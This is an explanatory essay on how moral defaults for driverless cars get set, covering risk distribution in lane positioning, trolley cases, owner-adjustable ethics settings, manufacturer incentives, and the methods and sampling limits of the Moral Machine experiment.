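# Who decides how machines should treat people: the role of researchers in setting moral defaults for autonomous systems

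## What a moral default is and why it needs a decision

A driverless car does all the driving itself, at least within set areas or conditions, so its software has to decide where in the lane to drive. Suppose the car is in a middle lane, passing between a truck and a cyclist. Moving away from the truck slightly raises the cyclist's chance of injury, while moving away from the cyclist puts more of the risk on the car's own passengers. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* to show that the gap on each side shifts risk among the car, the truck and the cyclist. Every position in the lane divides the risk in some way, so an engineer who programs the car to hold the exact centre has also set the cyclist's share, quite possibly without thinking about cyclists at all.

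A setting of this kind is a *moral default*, the way a machine treats people's competing interests unless someone changes it, whether or not anyone chose it on purpose. The team behind the Moral Machine, a website that has asked millions of visitors whom a driverless car should spare, also gives the example of hospital software in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist. A program that allocates scarce equipment such as ventilators can go by order of arrival, by life expectancy or chance of recovery, or by the patient's role in society, so that a transplant surgeon might come first. People disagree about which of these is fair, but whichever one the programmer writes down becomes the default.

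Driverless cars are the main example because they are already on the road in large numbers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was running a public driverless service in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 357,000 a week, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

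### How a default gets into a car

A Google patent, *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2013), shows fairly concretely how engineers might write such a setting. It describes a computer that identifies the objects around the car, estimates when the car will be alongside each of them, and works out how much sideways distance to keep based on the type of object. A large truck gets more room than a small car because trucks tend to wobble. Motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians get a lot of room because a collision would have worse consequences. The computer can look these distances up in a table, which can be based on observations of how people drive, on experience or on traffic guidelines.

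Sometimes the car cannot keep every distance at once. The computer then gives each distance a weight and looks for the safest compromise. Dolgov and Urmson's illustration has a fast motorcycle coming up on the right and a bridge pillar on the left. The pillar will not swerve, so the motorcycle gets the larger weight and the larger gap. Nobody would object to that. But put a cyclist where the pillar is, and the same weights settle whose safety margin shrinks first. (A patent is not evidence of what any car on the road does. It does show that the choice can come down to a number in a table.)

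Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, discusses a later patent by the same inventors with the same title. In it, a car between a large truck on its left and a small car on its right moves towards the small car. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more. Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, points out that this transfers risk from one party to another without anyone's consent. Goodall presumes that the car moves over because hitting the small car would do less harm overall, whereas the reason given in the 2013 patent is that trucks wobble. The added risk to the small car's driver is the same under either explanation.

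Goodall's other example concerns following distance. Some vehicles, mostly heavier ones, do unusually severe damage to whatever they hit, so a designer might reasonably program a driverless car to stay further behind them. The car would then follow small, cheap cars more closely and, over time, hit more of them. If people on low incomes own most of the cheap cars, a measure meant only to improve safety would expose poorer people to more crashes. Goodall concludes only that someone should have to justify the measure in moral terms, not that it is wrong.

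Human drivers make the same trade-offs. A driver who swerves slightly for a jaywalker takes on some risk to protect a stranger. But the driver acts once, on instinct, while a programmer may write the car's response years before the crash, and every car running that software repeats it. In a hypothetical case where a default raises the chance of hitting a cyclist from one in ten million passes to two in ten million, no passenger would notice, but there would be about 100 more collisions over a billion passes.

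A designer also can't avoid the decision by telling the car to brake whenever in doubt. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that driverless cars distribute risk among road users in regular traffic "either explicitly or implicitly", and that simple heuristics such as hitting the brakes do not remove the ethical questions. Copying human drivers is also a decision, though it may be a defensible one, because a table of distances that engineers build from human driving carries over whatever share of the risk human drivers now leave to cyclists.

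### Trolley cases and ordinary driving

Public discussion of driverless cars has mostly concerned a more dramatic situation, the *trolley case*, which is an imagined emergency where every available action harms someone and the only question is whom. In the best-known example, from the British philosopher Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. The tram will kill anyone on the track the driver chooses.

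Foot compared this driver with a judge. Rioters hold five hostages and demand a culprit, and the judge can save the five only by framing an innocent person and having him executed. Both cases exchange one life for five, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled at the judge. Foot wanted to know why. One answer is the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to aim at that harm. Foot came to prefer a different answer. The driver will injure somebody whatever happens, and so should do the least injury possible. The judge would be injuring one person to aid others, and the duty to give aid is generally weaker than the duty not to injure.

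In Awad and colleagues' driverless-car version, a car's brakes fail as it approaches five pedestrians crossing the street. The only way to miss them is to swerve into a barrier, which will kill the car's single passenger. What should the car do? What if there are three passengers, and two are children?

Foot's case was meant to test a doctrine, so it had to leave things out. Foot noted that in real life the one man might survive by finding a foothold on the side of the tunnel, but deliberately set such uncertainty aside. For someone programming a car, the uncertainty is most of the problem. Goodall imagines software that estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear, and must decide whether to change lanes. A trolley case leaves out this kind of decision under uncertainty.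 It also allows only two actions, while a real car could brake and swerve part of the way.

Goodall still finds trolley cases useful for exposing bad rules. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, a rule of maximising overall safety would always have it hit the one with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Many people would find it unfair to penalise that rider for taking the precaution. Awad and colleagues see the passing manoeuvre between truck and cyclist as a "statistical" trolley problem, with the same trade-offs spread over billions of small decisions. They defend answers to the all-or-nothing version as a starting point for studying this problem, but concede that those answers do not solve it.

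The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich goes further in an article for The Conversation, reprinted by *Smithsonian* magazine. He calls the extreme situations a distraction from harder questions about crosswalks and the traffic system. Because those questions concern everyone in a city, he argues, a city or a society has to agree on the answers.

### Two questions of equity

At present nobody agrees on moral defaults in any such way. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, observe that balancing safety, travel efficiency and driving ethics falls mainly to the car's designer. Whether that is unfair depends on whether fairness here means who has a say in the default or who bears its risks. An *equitable default* is fair in both respects, though a default can easily be fair in only one.

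In a hypothetical town, 900 of the 1,000 adults drive and the other 100 cycle. They all vote in a referendum, and the drivers' majority passes a rule that driverless cars should keep well clear of other cars even if that means passing closer to cyclists. Although everyone had an equal say, the rule puts the added risk on the cyclists, who are hurt most in a collision.

The reverse can happen too. Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated a car in 683 traffic scenarios and compared two ways of planning its path. The first counted only the risk to the car itself. The second also counted the risk as other road users would perceive it, since they may see the car late or not know what it is about to do. Under the second plan, the car's own risk rose by 7.5 to 8.7%, and the risk to each of the others fell by 8.4 to 22.3%. The other vehicles in the simulations did not react to the car, so the exact figures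 should not be given much weight. But if a manufacturer adopted the second plan without consulting passengers, pedestrians, cyclists or other road users, the *risk distribution*, meaning how the total chance of harm divides among them, might well be fairer than before.

To separate the two matters, Goodall uses a distinction from Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who works on risk, between people who are exposed to a risk, people who benefit from it and people who decide on it. These roles can overlap. A passenger in a driverless car is exposed to some risk but also gets the ride, while a cyclist alongside is exposed without benefiting from the trip or having any part in the decision.

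Hansson adds seven questions to ask about any decision involving risk. Some concern the outcome, such as how far the exposed people benefit and whether the distribution of risks and benefits is fair. Others concern how far the exposed people decide on the risk, whether they have the relevant information, and whether some of them cannot take part in the decision at all. The last question is whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure. A carmaker whose customers are the passengers could benefit from exposing people outside the car to risk.

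### Who should do what

Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist and one of the creators of the Moral Machine, has proposed a general scheme for bringing the public into such decisions. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) starts from an older engineering idea, the "human in the loop", in which an operator supervises an automated system, corrects it when it goes wrong and is accountable for the harm it causes. This works when everyone wants the same thing from the system, as when a pilot supervises an autopilot and all the passengers want to land safely.

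A program that controls millions of cars is different, because the people it affects want different things. An expert put in charge of it would still not know whose interests should give way. Rahwan therefore adds a social contract, which political philosophers since Hobbes have understood as an agreement among the people subject to a power about how that power may act. Society would have to resolve conflicts between values, such as security and privacy, and agree on who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens, for example how passengers and pedestrians should share the safety gains from driverless cars. Rahwan calls the result "society in the loop".

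Societies already make trade-offs of this sort. A speed limit of zero would eliminate road deaths, but it would also make driving impossible, so regulators look for a limit the public can accept and adjust it as they learn. Rahwan thinks the equivalent for driverless cars will be harder to find. A speed limit is one number posted on a sign, whereas a car's treatment of pedestrians results from many design choices and can shift as the software learns, beyond what the programmers intended.

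Awad and colleagues, with Rahwan among them, turn this into a division of labour with four parts:

- Engineers build the machines and explain what they are capable of doing.
- Scholars from the humanities, among them philosophers and lawyers, propose how the machines ought to behave and identify hidden moral hazards.
- Behavioural scientists measure how far the public trusts the machines and how it expects them to behave.
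- Regulators monitor how the machines perform in the real world, publish the data for engineers and citizens, and use their enforcement powers to change the incentives of the companies.

Awad and colleagues argue that engineers and ethicists lack a common language. Ethicists and legal scholars are trained to diagnose a violated norm, but seldom to state a recommendation in a form that someone could program. An engineer told to "treat cyclists fairly" still doesn't know how many centimetres to leave when passing one. Engineers, for their part, cannot always describe what their system will do in terms that an ethicist can assess. Many ethicists also ask what people should do, while companies care more about what their customers actually do.

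Social scientists would find out what people expect of the machines and put those expectations into terms precise enough for engineers to use. They would also develop measures of how the machines behave, so that citizens, or agencies acting for them, could check the behaviour against what they had asked for. Awad and colleagues expect this process to take many rounds and warn that it may be "painfully slow".

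This team built the Moral Machine, so their case for social scientists as go-betweens is also a case for their own kind of work. But they do not believe that answers from the website are enough on their own to inform the programming of cars, and they would leave the regulation of ethical trade-offs to policy experts rather than a referendum. They think these experts should know what the public wants and be ready to explain any departure from it. Rahwan similarly holds that lay people cannot master every policy question, but that experts alone cannot dictate what a society's values should be.

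All of this is a proposal. Awad and colleagues note that their scheme does not represent any actual regulatory system, and it rests on several assumptions that could be false. Surveys would have to measure what people really want from the machines, not just how they answer a particular kind of question. Someone would also need a defensible way to turn millions of conflicting answers into one rule. The town with 900 drivers is also a problem, since an accurate survey there would reflect the drivers' preference. In Rahwan's framework, stakeholders identify fundamental rights that the machines must respect. This could protect the cyclists, but only if the drivers accept that passing distance is a matter of rights.

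## Leaving the choice to owners or manufacturers

If the public doesn't decide how closely a car may pass a cyclist, someone else will. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) lists three groups that could: the consumers who buy the cars, the manufacturers who program them, and governments, which can restrict what manufacturers sell. If governments don't decide, the choice is left to the market. The paper is an early attempt to find out what buyers in that market would want.

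### Approving of one car and buying another

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys between June and November 2015. They recruited 1,928 US participants in all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each. Most of the questions were about a car that could save pedestrians only by killing its passengers.

In study one, 182 people considered a car that could either sacrifice one passenger or kill ten pedestrians, and 76% thought sacrificing the passenger was more moral. They also rated the most moral way to program such cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. A smaller share, 67%, expected cars to minimise casualties in practice.

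Study two (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved until it matched the level in study one.

In study three, 259 people imagined themselves in the car, some with a family member. In one version, which *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reuses to test language models, the car is on a bridge with 20 pedestrians ahead. It can spare them only by plunging into the river with the participant and a relative inside. Having a relative in the car made the sacrifice seem less moral, but the average rating stayed above the midpoint (the 95% confidence interval, a range very likely to contain the true average, was 54 to 66). On a scale of 1 to 100, participants' median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice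 them and their relative was 19. For a car that would protect them both even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died, it was 50.

In study four, 267 participants divided 100 points among different programs three times, based on how moral each program was, how comfortable they were with it in other people's cars, and how likely they were to buy it. A program that killed the passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for likelihood of buying. A program that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three. So participants were willing to buy a program that sacrificed one person to save ten, but less willing if that person was the buyer.

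The last two studies were about the law. In study five (376 people), participants gave a sacrifice the same high moral rating (median 70) whether a human driver or an algorithm made it. They were more willing to have the law enforce it for algorithms than for humans, but average support was below the midpoint in every scenario, and highest for an algorithm that saved ten people (interval 33 to 46). In study six (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without a government rule requiring it to minimise casualties, and 21 with one.

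Later studies have found both parts of this pattern. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) reviews a study by Joo and Kim (2023), which found that people rated casualty-minimising programs as more ethical and better for society than selfish ones. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) reports that Jia and colleagues found that robotaxi users prefer a program that puts the passenger's safety first.

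### The social dilemma

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, meaning that everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person gains by not cooperating. Suppose everyone in a country rides alone in a driverless car and also travels on foot. Each year, one car in a million must either kill its passenger or kill five pedestrians. The table gives one person's yearly risk of dying this way, in deaths per million.

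| | All other cars minimise deaths | All other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| **Own car minimises deaths** | 1 | 6 |
| **Own car protects its passenger** | 0 | 5 |

A car that minimises deaths adds 1 to its passenger's own risk. Other people's protective cars, which put their own passengers first, add 5, because each of these situations involves five pedestrians. Whatever others buy, a person is safer by 1 in a protective car, so a self-interested buyer would choose one. But if everybody does so, everybody's risk is 5, when it would be 1 if everybody chose cars that minimise deaths.

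A law could require all cars to minimise deaths, but Bonnefon and colleagues see two difficulties. Most people seem to disapprove of such a law, and it might put buyers off driverless cars, which would be worse if the cars prevent many ordinary crashes. In the example, the law saves 4 lives per million people a year. If driverless cars also prevented 40 ordinary road deaths per million people a year, the law would roughly cancel its own benefit by keeping a tenth of the population out of them.

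How seriously to take this depends on whether the surveys predict purchases, and I doubt that they predict them well. Nobody in 2015 could buy such a car. Participants answered after picturing their own deaths, with no price or safety record to consider and every outcome certain. Even the protective car scored only 50. The comparison between the two cars is more reliable than either number, since the same people rated both under the same conditions and clearly preferred the protective one. But it does not follow that a fifth of them, or any other share, would have bought the other car. Bonnefon and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk workers do not necessarily represent the US population, and that attitudes at the very beginning of a public issue may not last.

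### The case for letting owners choose

If people disagree about what a car should do, one solution is to let each of them choose. Jason Millar, a philosopher then teaching robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, argued for this in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). In his example, the "tunnel problem", a driverless car with one passenger is approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when a child falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill the passenger.

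Millar argues that the tunnel problem presents the passenger with an end-of-life decision, and that medicine has already worked out who should make those. Cancer patients decide whether to have chemotherapy, and dying patients decide whether to have CPR. A doctor who made these decisions for them would be paternalistic, even with the best intentions. By the same reasoning, an engineer who fixes the car's response for every customer imposes one answer to a deeply personal question that has no single right answer. As in medicine, Millar would require consent only for serious choices, and designers would have to judge which choices are serious enough.

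Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) reports a poll of the site's readers. Of the roughly 113 who answered, 64% would have the car hit the child. Asked who should decide, 44% said the passenger, 33% lawmakers and only 12% manufacturers or designers. The respondents chose to take part and 93 of them were men, so the poll is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

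*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a hypothetical control for making such a choice, with three settings. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its passenger to save others, in egoistic mode it always saves its passenger, and in impartial mode it counts all lives equally. If the passenger is in no danger and the choice is between several pedestrians and one passer-by, the car minimises deaths whatever the setting.

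They also describe a knob that turns continuously, because real outcomes are uncertain. The passenger picks a weight between 0 and 1 for their own life, and the rest goes to the other person's life. The car multiplies each weight by that person's chance of dying and picks the action with the lower result. If the passenger chooses 0.6, a pedestrian gets 0.4. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Going straight has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 70%, the result would be 0.28 and the car would go straight, whereas with equal weights it would still swerve.

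Contissa and colleagues' main argument for the knob is legal. A human driver who stays on course to save their own life can often plead necessity, even if several pedestrians die. A programmer is in no danger and chooses in advance, so they may not have that defence. Giving the passenger the choice could restore the defence, though the passenger might still have to pay compensation.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, sees the same shift of responsibility as a reason for suspicion. Lin (2014) warns in *Here's a terrible idea* that an adjustable setting might free the manufacturer from blame, but that users may then be blamed instead.

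### What about people outside the car?

Millar's comparison with medicine has a serious flaw, because a patient who refuses CPR risks only their own life, whereas a passenger who tells the car not to swerve also decides what happens to the child. The passenger's consent can justify the altruistic setting, which puts the passenger at risk, but not the egoistic one, which puts someone else at risk without their agreement.

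In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović puts this in terms of Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. I may use a delivery driver as a means to get my pizza because I can presume the driver agrees to that, but I can't presume they also agree to my car running them over to avoid crashing into a truck.

The knob would let owners endanger pedestrians to avoid a small risk to themselves. Contissa and colleagues consider a passenger who gives their own life a weight of 0.95, leaving 0.05 for a pedestrian's. If going straight would certainly kill the pedestrian and swerving carried a 10% risk to the passenger, the car would go straight (0.05 against 0.095). It would do the same whenever the risk to the passenger was above about 5.3%. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal. They would have each legal system set a limit on selfishness, and they expect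 selfish settings to cost more to insure. The limit would help pedestrians. The higher premium might discourage some owners, but a rich owner could pay it and leave the pedestrian in as much danger as before.

Gogoll and Müller (2017) raise a different objection, which Bracanović quotes at length. They argue that letting owners choose is bad for the owners too. Even people willing to sacrifice themselves to save a greater number would notice that selfish owners were taking advantage of them, and would eventually switch to selfish settings. Everyone would end up in the bottom right-hand cell of the table above. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the government to require one setting for all cars, which would minimise the harm to everyone affected. They think people would accept this out of self-interest, because it makes each of them safer overall.

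The argument is even stronger for a person who never rides in a driverless car. In the example, that person's risk is 0 if all cars minimise deaths and 5 if all cars protect their passengers. Owner choice gives them no say, because they have no car to set, and exposes them to the most risk, so it fails both tests of an equitable default.

A mandatory setting can also be unfair. In Goodall's example, a car programmed to minimise harm would hit the motorcyclist with a helmet rather than the one without. Bracanović objects that the state would also be using some people merely as means to save others, and that a majority vote would not make this right. Bracanović proposes having no ethics settings at all, meaning no rules that let a car choose one life over another. This might work for trolley cases, but it leaves open where in its lane a car should drive.

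*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* defends a hybrid of legally required default settings and some user choice. Whether this protects pedestrians depends on how far users can depart from the default. One option is to let passengers take on more risk themselves but never pass more of it to others. This fits a principle Lin has suggested in Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, that whoever introduces a new risk to society, such as a robot car, should bear the brunt of it.

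### What manufacturers have reason to do

Carmakers do not have to offer a knob, and if they don't, they make the choice themselves. In an interview with Bodnar (2019), in *A scientist's opinion*, Lin describes this as the normal arrangement for new products. Companies develop products in response to market pressure, and public pressure sometimes leads regulators to step in when products are dangerous, as drugs and vehicles are. Lin thinks this arrangement "seems correct", but also that the programming of a driverless car is ultimately a political decision that needs the public's support. Lin regards having no policy as a policy too, because it leaves the matter to market forces such as price and branding, which do not necessarily promote social responsibility.

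Contissa and colleagues point out that passengers choose which car to buy or rent, so manufacturers who fix the setting themselves will be under market pressure to favour passengers.

Manufacturers also face pressure not to favour a car's occupants. Contissa and colleagues think that no jurisdiction would accept a car programmed to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger, and carmakers do not want a reputation for selling one. Daimler, the maker of Mercedes cars, denied, apparently in autumn 2016, that it had decided in favour of the occupants. According to Autohub, the company said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh human lives against each other, and that it would do what the law and social acceptance allow.

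I think this kind of pressure works much better on dramatic rules than on small adjustments. A rule to sacrifice pedestrians would cause a scandal, but a slightly more aggressive driving style would pass for a product feature. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, chief technology officer of Mobileye, which supplies driving software to large carmakers, says in *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024) that the trade-off between safety and speed affects 99% of the moral questions about driverless cars. Mobileye can adjust its software to drive more aggressively in a sports car and with the most emphasis on safety in a minivan. The sports car's buyer gets the performance, but other people on the road share the risk.

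A manufacturer that keeps the usual method for classifying camera images sets a moral default without consulting passengers or other road users, and may not notice doing so. The usual method picks the likeliest answer, which treats every mistake as equally bad. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that assigns a 60% probability to empty street and 40% to a dog. The usual method answers "street". If missing a dog is twice as bad as reporting one that isn't there, the expected harm is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for "street" and 0.6 for "dog", so the system should answer "dog". Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD, asked the public how bad various mistakes would be. People who answered as passengers gave significantly different ratings from people who answered as road users outside the car, and such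 differences affected how reliably the system detected pedestrians close to the car.

### What Waymo has disclosed

Waymo told California's regulator in 2025 that it had released dozens of safety studies and white papers since 2009. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the company's use of "avoidance of unreasonable risk", a common principle in automotive safety. Slides by Victor (2021) show that Waymo applies this principle itself. Before new software goes out to the fleet, a group from across the company checks its performance against targets set in advance, and Waymo's Safety Board gives final approval. *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (CleanTechnica, 2025) reports that by June 2025 Waymo was using twelve criteria to judge whether its cars were ready.

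Waymo does not appear to have published how its software weighs a passenger's risk against that of a pedestrian or cyclist. It has said more about animals. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, told Berk that for large animals the car prioritises reducing the potential for human injury, and that for small ones such as chipmunks it takes into account that braking or swerving can itself be dangerous.

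Waymo publishes crash outcomes on its safety page, and for many purposes those matter more than the weights. But they don't show whether the cars treat people fairly. Suppose a company's cars cut injuries to passengers by 90% and injuries to cyclists by 50%, compared with human drivers. Both groups would be safer, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the difference came from the physics of bicycles or from a decision to favour passengers.

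Outsiders also depend on companies to report honestly. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver struck her. California regulators fined Cruise and concluded that it had been less than truthful about what happened, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

### When the passenger does not own the car

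Most arguments about owner choice assume a private car. In a robotaxi, the owner is a company and the passenger may be in the car for ten minutes. Millar's argument still applies to some extent, because it depends on the passenger's life being at stake, not on who bought the car. Passengers could choose a setting in an app before each ride, but a person crossing the street would then face a different rule depending on who had booked the car.

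If the company instead uses one setting for its whole fleet, the result resembles Gogoll and Müller's mandatory setting, except that a private company chose it. Passengers within the fleet can't switch to selfish settings at each other's expense, so the social dilemma now arises between rival companies. Jia and colleagues' finding suggests that a rival might win customers by advertising that its cars put passengers first.

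Secrecy limits this kind of competition, since passengers can't choose a service for a preference they don't know about. It also prevents pedestrians and cyclists from objecting. Waymo's hundreds of thousands of weekly rides in California show that people will get into a driverless car without a published answer to the tunnel problem, but they aren't evidence for the assumption behind the fear of regulation, that the same people would refuse a car they knew to be impartial.

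A robotaxi company also has interests that differ from its passengers'. Berk notes that faster trips would let a company fit in more rides and make more profit, but possibly with more danger. A company with a fleet could also have its cars favour each other over everyone else's in a conflict. Shalev-Shwartz thinks all cars should treat each other equally, but Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Guidehouse Insights, told Berk in 2024 that companies could decide otherwise. Berk found no regulation on the matter.

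## How researchers measure what the public wants

Owners and companies can set a car's moral defaults without consulting anyone outside it. Researchers have tried to hear from everyone by collecting *preference data*, records of what people say a machine should do. The largest collection comes from the Moral Machine website. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions made there by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories between June 2016 and December 2017. A sample that large contains very little statistical noise, but it can still misrepresent what the public wants because of who answered or how the site posed the question.

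### Inside the Moral Machine

Visitors to the site see a driverless car that cannot avoid killing someone. In one example, its brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. This is a *forced choice*, a question that offers two options and no way to say "neither" or "treat them alike".

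A session consists of 13 such dilemmas. The software generates one at random. The other 12 consist of two on each of six features of the possible victims: gender, age, fitness, social status, species (human or pet) and number. In each of these 12, the software also randomly varies three features of the situation: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Together, the nine features allow about 26 million different dilemmas.

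The Moral Machine is a *conjoint experiment*, a survey that randomly varies several features of two options so that researchers can separate each feature's effect on people's choices. Awad and colleagues measure each effect as an *average marginal component effect*. For age, this is the probability that participants spare a younger group minus the probability that they spare an older one, averaged over the dilemmas' other features.

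As an invented example of the calculation, suppose that 800 answers are about a younger group and an older group of the same size, and that the only other feature that varies is which group is crossing legally.

| Who is crossing legally | Dilemmas | Younger group spared | Older group spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger group | 400 | 340 | 60 |
| Older group | 400 | 240 | 160 |

Participants spare the younger group 580 times and the older group 220 times, so the effect of age is (580 − 220) / 800 = 0.45. In the same answers, they spare the law-abiding group 340 + 160 = 500 times and the jaywalkers 300 times, so the effect of obeying the law is (500 − 300) / 800 = 0.25.

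The calculation works because chance decides which group obeys the law. If the younger group had obeyed it in 600 of the 800 dilemmas, and people had answered in the same proportions, they would have spared the young 630 times. The measured effect of age would then have been 0.575, because it would have included some of the effect of crossing legally.

An average like this can hide a lot of disagreement. An effect of 0.45 might mean that nearly everyone leans somewhat towards the young. But the figure would be the same if 45% of answers always favoured the young and the other 55% ignored age, since answers that ignore age split evenly between the two groups and cancel out.

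### What visitors chose

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect of age was 0.49, so the younger group survived about three times in four. (A German government commission said in 2017 that cars must not distinguish people by age.) Visitors also favoured law-abiding pedestrians, people of higher status, fit people and women, though less strongly. They had only weak preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course over swerving.

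Awad and colleagues also ranked the individual characters by how often visitors spared them. Babies, girls, boys and pregnant women ranked highest. Criminals ranked below dogs and just above cats, which suggests that visitors would not defend every choice they made as a policy in public.

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents, computed the nine effects for each, and grouped countries with similar results. Three clusters emerged:

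- A Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- A Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries together with France and some territories with French influence.

The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a strong preference for women.

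Individual countries differ by more than the clusters suggest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) takes scores from the Moral Machine's public results page, where 0 marks the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 the strongest. For sparing more lives, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. For sparing the young, Mexico scores 0.68, the United States 0.63, Japan 0.28 and China 0.10. Because the scores are relative, Japan's zero means that the site's visitors from Japan gave the number of lives less weight than visitors from any other ranked country did, though they may still have given it some weight.

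Visitors from richer countries and countries with a stronger rule of law were harder on pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues presume that people in poorer countries with weaker institutions are more tolerant because they see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it. People may also be more tolerant where roads have few crossings or broken signals, since crossing illegally may be the only way to get to the other side. Whatever the cause, a carmaker that gave jaywalkers less protection everywhere would be applying a norm from countries with strong institutions to pedestrians in places where fewer people share it.

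### Who answered

People chose to take part in the Moral Machine after finding the site or getting a link from a friend, so they were not a random sample of the world's population. After a session they could fill in a survey about themselves, and about 586,000 of the 2.3 million participants did so. Only 27% of these respondents were women, and most respondents had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Very little is known about the other three-quarters of participants beyond the country they logged in from.

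Awad and colleagues compared the preferences of men and women, older and younger respondents, richer and poorer, more and less educated, conservative and progressive, and religious and non-religious. The two groups did not have opposite preferences in any of these comparisons. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, but women's preference was stronger.

Awad and colleagues also reweighted the US answers to match the American Community Survey, a large government survey, on gender, age, income and education. If women make up 27% of a sample but half of the population, reweighting counts each woman's answer about 1.85 times and each man's about 0.68 times. The effects kept the same direction and order, except for the preference between passengers and pedestrians. They note that this was the second smallest effect, so a small shift could change it. But the makeup of the sample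 did affect the result that bears most directly on how a car should divide risk between its customers and everyone else.

Reweighting can correct for having too few women or too few old people, but not for differences between the people who came to the site and similar people who stayed away. Suppose a town has 1,000 retired women, 20 of whom enjoy the game and play it. Reweighting makes those 20 stand for all 1,000. If many of the other 980 stayed away because they think a car should never choose its victims by age, their view is not counted, no matter how large the weights are. The same goes for people who opened the site, disliked the question and left. Awad and colleagues did not collect people's reasons for dropping out.

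The researchers also cite, as evidence of reliability, that visitors from countries culturally closer to the United States answered more like American visitors (a correlation of 0.49). This is good evidence that people weren't clicking at random, but much weaker evidence that they represent their countries. Young, educated men in Japan and the United States could differ from each other in the expected way while both groups also differ from older women in their own countries.

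Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word. They add that the sample is arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt driverless cars early. That would help a study of customers, but it is a problem for setting an equitable default, because early adopters will mostly be passengers and people outside the car have had the least say so far. The site's 20 characters also include no cyclists or wheelchair users, so its 40 million decisions don't show how much room people think a car should leave either group.

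### Adding a third answer

The strongest challenge to the results is that the question forces people to choose. A visitor who thinks a car should ignore a pedestrian's gender still has to click on either the man or the woman. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can answer that the car should ignore such differences.

Their main study surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, not counting those who failed attention checks. The samples roughly matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity. About half the participants answered forced choices, such as whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. The others answered the same questions but could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. The forced-choice answers closely matched those from the Moral Machine. For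 example, 87.7% of people who had to choose between men and women saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Most people also chose equal treatment on every other question except whether to save more people or fewer.

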